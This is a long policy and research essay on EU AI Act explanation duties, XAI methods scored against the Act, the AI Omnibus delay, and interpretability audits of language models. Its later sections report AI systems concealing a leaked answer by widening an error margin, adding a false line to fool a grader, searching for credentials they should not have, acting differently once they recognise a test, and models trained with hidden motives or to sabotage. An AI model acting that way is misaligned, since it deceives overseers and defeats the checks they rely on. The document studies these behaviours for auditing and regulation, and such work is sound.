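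The problem grows when the provider has bought the central component from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), by researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines a recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores the match and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. If the model's maker keeps its methods secret, the tool's provider may lack the evidence it needs to show compliance. The employer and the applicant then get an incomplete account. Punzi and colleagues reason from a simplified design and did not measure how often this happens. They deliberately chose a hard case, and a tool built on simple keyword matching would be much easier to explain.

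As a partial remedy, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This gives a toolmaker a legal basis for asking a model developer questions, though a small toolmaker may have little bargaining power against a large developer. The agreement is meant to help the provider comply, so it benefits the employer only indirectly.

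*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding a card in clear language to explanations of individual outputs. If providers supplied such cards, deployers could use them to interpret results and to answer requests under Article 86. The card would have to be correct, and the deployer would have to add an account of what its own staff did.

Read literally, Article 86 might bind neither a credit agency nor the bank that buys its score. The article applies to a deployer that takes the decision. The agency operates the AI system but does not decide on the loan, while the bank decides but may have bought only the score, without using the system under its own authority. The Court refused to accept a similar gap under the GDPR. Under SCHUFA, an agency itself owes the GDPR explanation when a lender draws strongly on its score. The Court would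 have good reason to reject the gap in Article 86 too.

### Ten methods, scored against the Act

A deployer that has access to the system still needs a way to produce an explanation. Many post-hoc methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. LIME and SHAP both do this. SHAP's numbers are Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

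φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are *n* inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. *v(S)* is the average score when the software fixes only the inputs in *S* at the applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the average score when input *i* is added to *S*, and the first bracket weights each set so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

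The phone company's formula from the earlier example shows the result. It gave the refused applicant 444 points. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,500 a month, has half a missed payment on file and has lived at the same address for five years, which yields 630 points. Because the formula simply adds up its inputs, each Shapley value is the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average:

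- income: 8 × (18 − 25) = −56
- missed payments: −60 × (2 − 0.5) = −90
- years at address: 10 × (1 − 5) = −40

Together they account for the whole 186-point gap. The applicant can see that the missed payments hurt her most, but she would need a counterfactual to learn what would have brought her to 500.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten explanation methods against the Act. They went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and concentrated on those that at least ten surveys cited. Each method received marks from 1 to 5 for seven properties in three groups:

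- faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning
- robustness, or whether it stays the same under small changes and resists manipulation
- complexity, which covers how few factors it uses and how much detail it gives

A legal expert among the three worked out which properties each provision demands. For Article 86, they decided that explanations must be stable and short, and must name the factors that mattered and no others. Resistance to manipulation is a partial requirement, with a weight of 0.5 instead of the 1 given to mandatory properties. To score a method, they divide its marks by 5, take the weighted average within each group of properties and average the groups. DiCE, a method that generates several counterfactuals, gets 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.40.

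The paper reports only the three best methods for each provision. The table below applies the paper's marks and formula to all ten methods for Article 86.

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a contribution for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | a short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | rules chosen with SHAP's help | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
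| CEM | the fewest factors whose presence or absence settles the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | a curve for one person as one input varies | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | weighted rules taken from many decision trees | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | a branching stand-in for the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
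| LIME | a simple formula valid near one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| PDP | an average curve for everyone | – | – | – | excluded |

PDP does not qualify under Article 86 because it describes a system in general, while the article concerns a single decision. SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76).

SHAP's lead is fairly secure if one accepts the marks, but the order below it is not. RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE are tied, but only RuleSHAP appears in the published top three. If DiCE's stability mark rose from 1 to 2, it would move into second place with a score of 0.71. Sovrano and colleagues tested the ranking's sensitivity by varying the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks, which are the weaker part. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the three researchers then revised every one after consulting the literature.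 They warn that the marks are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set, and that a high score does not prove compliance.

SHAP's perfect faithfulness score also assumes exact calculation. With 30 inputs, the general formula sums over more than half a billion sets of the other inputs for each input, so software often approximates the result, and some approximations are less faithful. In the study, no real applicants saw explanations from a deployed system.

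SHAP also doesn't fully match Article 86. It can show an applicant how the software arrived at 444 points, but not how much attention the employee paid to that score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* likewise finds methods for generating explanations inadequate in credit scoring and calls for a broad interpretation of the word "explanation".

### Does any duty require a look at model internals?

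All ten methods work from inputs and outputs alone, and Sovrano and colleagues still regard them as candidates for meeting the Act's explanation duties.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human operators can understand how they work, which favours transparency by design over explanations produced afterwards. The Act's text gives this reading some support. Article 13 refers to the transparency of the system's "operation", and providers must document the system's general logic, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider probably could not document these honestly for a neural network without studying its internals.

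The wording of the duties suggests that they do not require providers to inspect a model's internals. Article 13 defines sufficient transparency by what the deployer can do with the output, and its long list of required instructions does not mention weights or activations. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those "available". Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which they can do by measuring performance. The duty to document the relevance of parameters more plausibly concerns the main design choices and inputs, since nobody can state the relevance of each weight in a model with billions of them.

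The second reading is stronger, because no article on high-risk systems makes examining a model's internals a general duty. A provider may examine them to comply, and for some systems that may be the best way to find a fault.

The Act comes closest to providing for inspection of a model's internals in Annex VII, which governs checks by notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products. A notified body can make a reasoned request for white-box access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, but only if all other reasonable means of checking the system have proved insufficient. Providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves without involving a notified body. Where a notified body does get access, it checks whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, which do not include a check for hidden aims.

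### Why the EU postponed the rules

The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

According to a CMS guide promoted by Microsoft, the Commission's reasons were practical: the harmonised standards were not ready, member states were still setting up their authorities, and some had not designated any bodies to assess conformity. Harmonised standards turn general requirements such as "sufficiently transparent" into technical specifications, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies. Without them, companies would have had to guess how to meet the requirements.

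EDRi and other civil society organisations opposed the delay, arguing that it left people without safeguards against systems that employers, lenders and public authorities were already using. They also opposed a proposal to end the registration requirement for systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3). Legislators kept the requirement, but providers no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption.

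The Commission's argument is convincing for the technical requirements but much weaker for Article 26(11), because an employer does not need a harmonised standard to tell applicants that software will rank them.

Article 111(2) strengthens the objection by exempting older systems. A provider that lawfully places even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. CMS recommends this to businesses as "a strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private-sector systems have no such end date. A scoring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its design did not change significantly.

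### Is Article 86 already in force?

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Article 26(11) is in Section 3, so the duty to tell people about Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of postponements, so it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

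The right to an explanation under Article 86 nevertheless has little practical application yet. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which Article 6(2) classifies as high-risk. Article 6(2) is part of Section 1 and does not apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the postponed timetable.

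Someone refused a loan today could answer that Annex III already describes creditworthiness checks in plain words, and that the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86. The original Act applied the later date for regulated products to Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". The amended text names particular sections instead, which suggests that everything else kept its date.

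Article 111(2) makes this argument hard to win. For high-risk systems placed on the market before the new deadline, "this Regulation" applies to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Operators include deployers, and Article 86 is part of the Regulation. Every Annex III system in use today is on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading its deployer owes no explanation under Article 86 yet, and a private company might never owe one for an unchanged system. CMS reads the exemption more narrowly, as relief from Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. On that view, Article 86 would also cover older systems once the classification applies. The literal reading fits the text better, but it would deprive many people of the right for years, and only the Court can settle the question.

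Article 86 probably does not yet give affected people a claim that a court would enforce. Deployers can still use it as a guide if they are preparing for 2027 or want to give explanations voluntarily. People who need an explanation today have to rely on the GDPR or on sector-specific rules.

Bulgarian judges have already asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the AI Act. In the first case, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that the customer invoked Article 86 against the company's automatic calculation of its fees, and that the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions. The Sofia court later sent a second reference in the same dispute, which the Court of Justice rejected as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 because it lacked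 sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

The other case is a dispute between two insurers in which a court expert used software to prepare his report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, sets out ten questions from the same Sofia court. One asks whether the expert must give "a full account of the algorithm", including elementary calculations. Others ask whether a court can seek an interpretation of the Act before the relevant provisions apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier. According to EU Law Radar, a duty to disclose the algorithm in full would make proprietary software almost unusable in court, but without such a duty, the software's licence would determine how much anyone could explain.

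The Court may never reach that question. Smith (May 2026) judged in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither the first telecoms reference nor the insurers' case could yet succeed under Article 86. Besides the timing problem, both disputes fit Annex III poorly. Its entry on the justice system covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, but the expert's software did actuarial arithmetic.

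## What safety researchers look for inside a model

An expert could probably write out for a judge all the arithmetic that the software in the Bulgarian insurance dispute performed. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word, and a complete list of them would not show whether the model has a hidden aim. Safety researchers instead look for particular patterns in the model's activations. For example, they might look for signs that the model has recognised a scenario as a test, or that it represents its own action as against the rules.

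Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several examinations of this kind. Researchers there and elsewhere have also trained models to hide something and then checked whether an auditor could find it.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The probe in the example of the hacking problems learned its weights by training. Researchers can also build a simpler one from averages. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, so that one prompt describes a test and its partner describes the same situation without mentioning a test. They record the activations on both and subtract:

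v = average activations on test prompts − average activations on their partners

A new prompt with activations *a* gets the score *v · a*. Suppose activations had only two numbers (real ones have thousands), with an average of (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on the others. Then *v*, the first average minus the second, is (2, 0). The test average scores 6 and the other scores 2. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the test average's score.

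Steering uses the same direction to change the model while it runs. If researchers subtract half of *v* from (2.5, 4), they get (1.5, 4), which scores 3 and looks more like an ordinary situation. The model then continues its calculation from the altered numbers. If its behaviour changes, the direction has some influence on that behaviour, which the probe alone could not show.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder when they don't know which pattern to look for. This is a separate, small neural network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few ingredients from a very long menu:

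a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at the moment, which is usually zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and a larger λ increases the penalty. The features have no names, so a researcher or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and the words it makes more likely, then gives it a label such as "fake or suspicious content".

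Techniques other than probes can also mislead. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a feature may not activate in some cases that its label covers, and that steering may work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

### The audit of a model with a hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams try to identify it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

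*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its motive. During training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers so that the language model learns to give high-scoring ones. The researchers invented an Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on documents about this paper, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

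An auditor who notices the chocolate has found one of the model's odd habits. To succeed, the auditor must discover the motive that explains all of them, which is to exploit what the model has learned about the errors of reward models.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by finding incriminating data. An auditor of a real model cannot count on such documents existing, because a hidden aim might not come from any particular set of data.

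Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under examination. One of them, the verbaliser, receives the activations *a* and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to restore the activations. Training minimises the average of

‖a − reconstruction‖²

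so the verbaliser learns to write texts that preserve as much of *a* as possible. Nothing in this objective requires the texts to make sense to people. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, and later checked for a private code by paraphrasing its texts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

The new auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the published audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that without access to the training data, agents with the new tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbaliser's texts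 for that answer, and found a description of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea behind it.

The result is encouraging but depended on a good choice of layer. The researchers read the activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have such work to guide the choice. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, its texts mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

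Training data were also more useful than activations in this case. Agents that could search the early training data often found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately, and the new tool did not help them further. Agents that also received the later training data did worse because they mostly searched there. Training data are not part of a model's internals, so an inspector with only white-box access could not have searched them.

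### Tests from the outside often do better

Testing a method on one model with one motive gives limited evidence of how well it works. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess.

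An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. The table shows how often one of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion | has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling | has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
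| Prefilling | fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | pushes the activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

For the three successful tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. The same tools brought no improvement when the agent used them without this help. None of the three requires access to activations, but an inspector would need permission to send text outside the normal chat format.

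Tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Among models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering was particularly harmful because it led models to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

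Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they had some successes. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 of 16 with prefilling. On the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

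*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, where ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

These comparisons weaken the case for relying on today's white-box tools, but they don't settle whether inspectors need access to internals. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench show up in a model's answers once someone finds the right prompt. A model that deliberately fails a dangerous task may give no such sign. Sheshadri and colleagues mention auditing games, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models. The evaluator had the same problem with the hacking tasks. Because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which can leave unusually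 clear traces, the white-box tools may do even worse on aims that arise on their own.

### Does Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognises tests?

Nobody knows in advance what is inside a commercial model. While training Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing more and more often that a scenario looked like a test. After writing this, models rarely do anything harmful. Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, but that helps only if it always does so. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's document on the model's capabilities and safety, therefore examines whether unspoken suspicion also affected the model's behaviour.

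The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activation only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

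They then used steering to suppress 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The next table gives the results for three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Model mentions a test | Misconduct, unaltered | Misconduct, direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
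|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan could expose this, but a maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence unnoticed. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete it, without mentioning that the scenario might be a test. When researchers suppressed one direction in the model's internal activations, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence.

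Steering can also damage a model, and the damage alone might make it misbehave. To check this, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. Some of the 14 directions may also have carried information about ethics, although the prompts used to derive them don't refer to good or bad conduct. The altered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, so the steering may have impaired its judgement.

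In a separate analysis of 1,000 runs of the earlier version in which nobody interfered with the model, four of the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly.

So recognising tests probably accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, and the ordinary test results made it look slightly safer than it was. After steering, the most common failure was going along with harmful instructions, and the experiment did not reveal a scheming model. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as its predecessors in every steering experiment on the final version. Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

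Anthropic found in 2026 that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour were modest.

### A leaked answer and an attempt to hide it

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where the model's internals helped establish what had happened. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing how it had obtained it, and widened the margin of error so that the answer would not look suspiciously precise.

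The model's conduct alone does not show whether the broad search was an accident. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating and to having privileged information became strongly active, and features for avoiding suspicion followed as the model chose the margin of error. Anthropic concluded that the search was accidental but the cover-up was not. The second conclusion is better supported, because the model had also written down its reasons for choosing that margin. The first relies on the tool having detected no worrying features during the search, and the tool can miss things. Anthropic saw cover-ups in only a few cases, all with earlier versions of the model.

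The same investigation showed that a feature's label reveals little about its effect. In another session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model more often stopped and refused. When they weakened it, the idea of searching the memory did not come up, and the model went about the task in ordinary ways. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. An inspector who finds such a feature active has evidence that the model represents the risk, but cannot tell from this whether the feature makes the action more or less likely.

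Anthropic reported a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that it shouldn't be taking them.

### Reading a chain of thought

A chain of thought is output, so anyone who receives it can read it without access to the model's internals. Reading it would have been enough to expose the cover-up of the leaked answer. The text can also affect what a model does. When Anthropic put Mythos Preview back in situations where it had acted destructively, the model was less likely to do so again if it first reasoned in writing.

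A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the accuracy of that model's written reasoning as uncertain. In its assessment of Sonnet 4.5, the company acknowledged that it lacked good methods for deciding when to trust such text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested disclosure in a toy experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. To check that the reward was the cause, they took the verbaliser's description of the activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the edited text back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and random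 steering had less effect. However, the model's behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt, and the example answer in the paper is just a number, which leaves little room to disclose anything.

More realistic tests also revealed unspoken influences. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do damage while writing code, the verbaliser's texts indicated that the model recognised that it was being tested in 16% of cases, without ever saying so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

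These percentages are rough because they depend on the number of samples. The researchers sampled 50 points from each response and counted the model as aware if the text for any one of them referred to a test. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage, and reading the chain of thought would have worked better.

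Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated audits, and most of it was unspoken. Of about 2,700 turns of real programming work within the company, only seven showed any. During training, the model also used macros (small automated routines) in a task that forbade them, and added a line to its program declaring that it had used none. Its written output didn't explain the line, but the verbaliser described it as a trick to fool the grader.

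### Showing that a danger is absent

A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If a direction is active during misconduct, and steering along it changes the behaviour while steering in random directions doesn't, then the direction contributes to that behaviour in the situations tested. Researchers would need much more evidence to show that a model has a lasting aim.

It is much harder to learn anything from finding nothing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive like the one in the audit. She runs an agent that finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

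(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

which has hardly changed. Twenty independent failures would bring it down to about 0.4%. But the runs would not be independent if they all read the same unsuitable layer, and then the twentieth would add almost nothing to the first.

A sparse autoencoder has a similar weakness, because the features it has learned may not include the relevant one. Anthropic compared early and late versions of Sonnet 4.5 and found no features for deception or secrecy that had grown, but it called the experiments "far from airtight". Different tools can also give conflicting results. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic's probe for test awareness was noisy and matched the verbaliser's results only weakly.

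Researchers can also describe the same mechanism differently, and a finding that depends on who did the analysis is of little use to an inspector. Lan and colleagues report that two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced one behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Sharkey and colleagues had warned in their 2025 review that such studies leave much room for subjective interpretation unless researchers test their hypotheses extensively.

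Auditors can already catch a model that doesn't hide its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

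The nonprofit evaluator METR has examined Anthropic's broader case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

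## How the Code was drafted and what was contested

Anthropic examined its models' activations voluntarily. Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025, giving the EU an opportunity to make such examinations standard for every provider of a leading model.

### The articles behind the Code

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI systems according to their intended purpose, which does not work well for a model with no particular purpose. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its version in late 2022. After ChatGPT made such models famous, the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that the industry should regulate itself through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 put a few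 short, binding duties into the Act and left the details to a code of practice.

Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. Providers must document the model, including its training and test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". This last duty is the closest the rules on general-purpose models come to an explanation duty. The maker of a recruitment tool could use this information to find out what the underlying model does badly, but a rejected applicant could not.

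Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

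The article names only one method of evaluation, adversarial testing. It does not mention weights or activations, or specify whether the provider or an outsider does the testing. But the state of the art changes, so a technique that is experimental today could later become part of the duty.

Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that would fill in these details, including the types of systemic risk and their sources. The Code was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had been ready by August, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

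### Thirteen chairs and nearly 1,000 participants

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and gave them organisational support and legal advice. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, the technical mitigation of those risks, and their governance inside companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

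*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the Code. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November and described it as "light in detail". It contained many open questions, including how deep an independent expert's access to a model should be. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December, added much more detail and a set of numerical targets. For example, large providers were to devote at least 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research.

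*Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives 11 March 2025 as the date of the third draft and 30 March as the deadline for comments. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the numerical targets and cut the commitments from 21 to 18. The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties started to apply.

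### How discrimination left the list

Each draft had a list of risks that every signatory would have to assess. The table shows how the list changed.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | listed | listed | listed | listed |
| Cyber offence | listed | listed | listed | listed |
| Harmful manipulation | listed | listed | listed | listed |
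| Loss of control | listed | listed as loss of human oversight | listed | listed |
| Automated AI research | listed | part of loss of human oversight | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | listed | listed | optional | no separate entry |

Of the risks on the list, discrimination was the closest to the concerns behind the explanation duties. The four remaining risks are largely those that safety evaluators test for. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

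According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

The chairs had explained in December that they chose the risks by considering, among other things, whether a risk was specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires, and whether a provider could assess it by studying the model. Discrimination fits the first criterion badly, because a credit-scoring formula with three variables can also discriminate. The December draft traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", its tendencies to behave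 in certain ways, rather than to its capabilities.

The same draft contained a good argument for keeping discrimination on the list. If many companies build on one model, all their products can inherit the same illegal bias. A nurse with a foreign diploma might then be rejected by every hospital in the country, even if each one bought its recruitment software from a different company. The Act's definition of systemic risk also explicitly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights.

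The criteria do not fully explain the outcome either. Microsoft wanted the chairs to remove manipulation from the list because manipulation depends heavily on how a company deploys a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. Much the same is true of discrimination, yet the chairs kept manipulation and made discrimination optional.

At the time, they could expect the Act's high-risk rules to address discrimination in hiring and lending from August 2026, because the AI Omnibus had not yet postponed those rules.

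### Less for the public to read

Critics also complained that each draft gave the public less information than the last. In November, the chairs wanted signatories to publish their safety framework, which sets out how a company manages systemic risks, and their report on each model, with sensitive passages removed. Providers replied that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The December draft let them publish similar documents instead, such as the system cards many companies already produced. The final Code requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

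In December, the chairs also dropped two requirements that the first draft had set for reports to the AI Office. The AI Office would have received each report before the decision it concerned, and the report would have had to be the same one the company used internally. The chairs explained that providers feared submitting a report in advance would look like asking for permission. Some respondents found the requirement for identical reports onerous and thought it could harm internal decisions. The chairs gave the example of a legal department that might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could start it.

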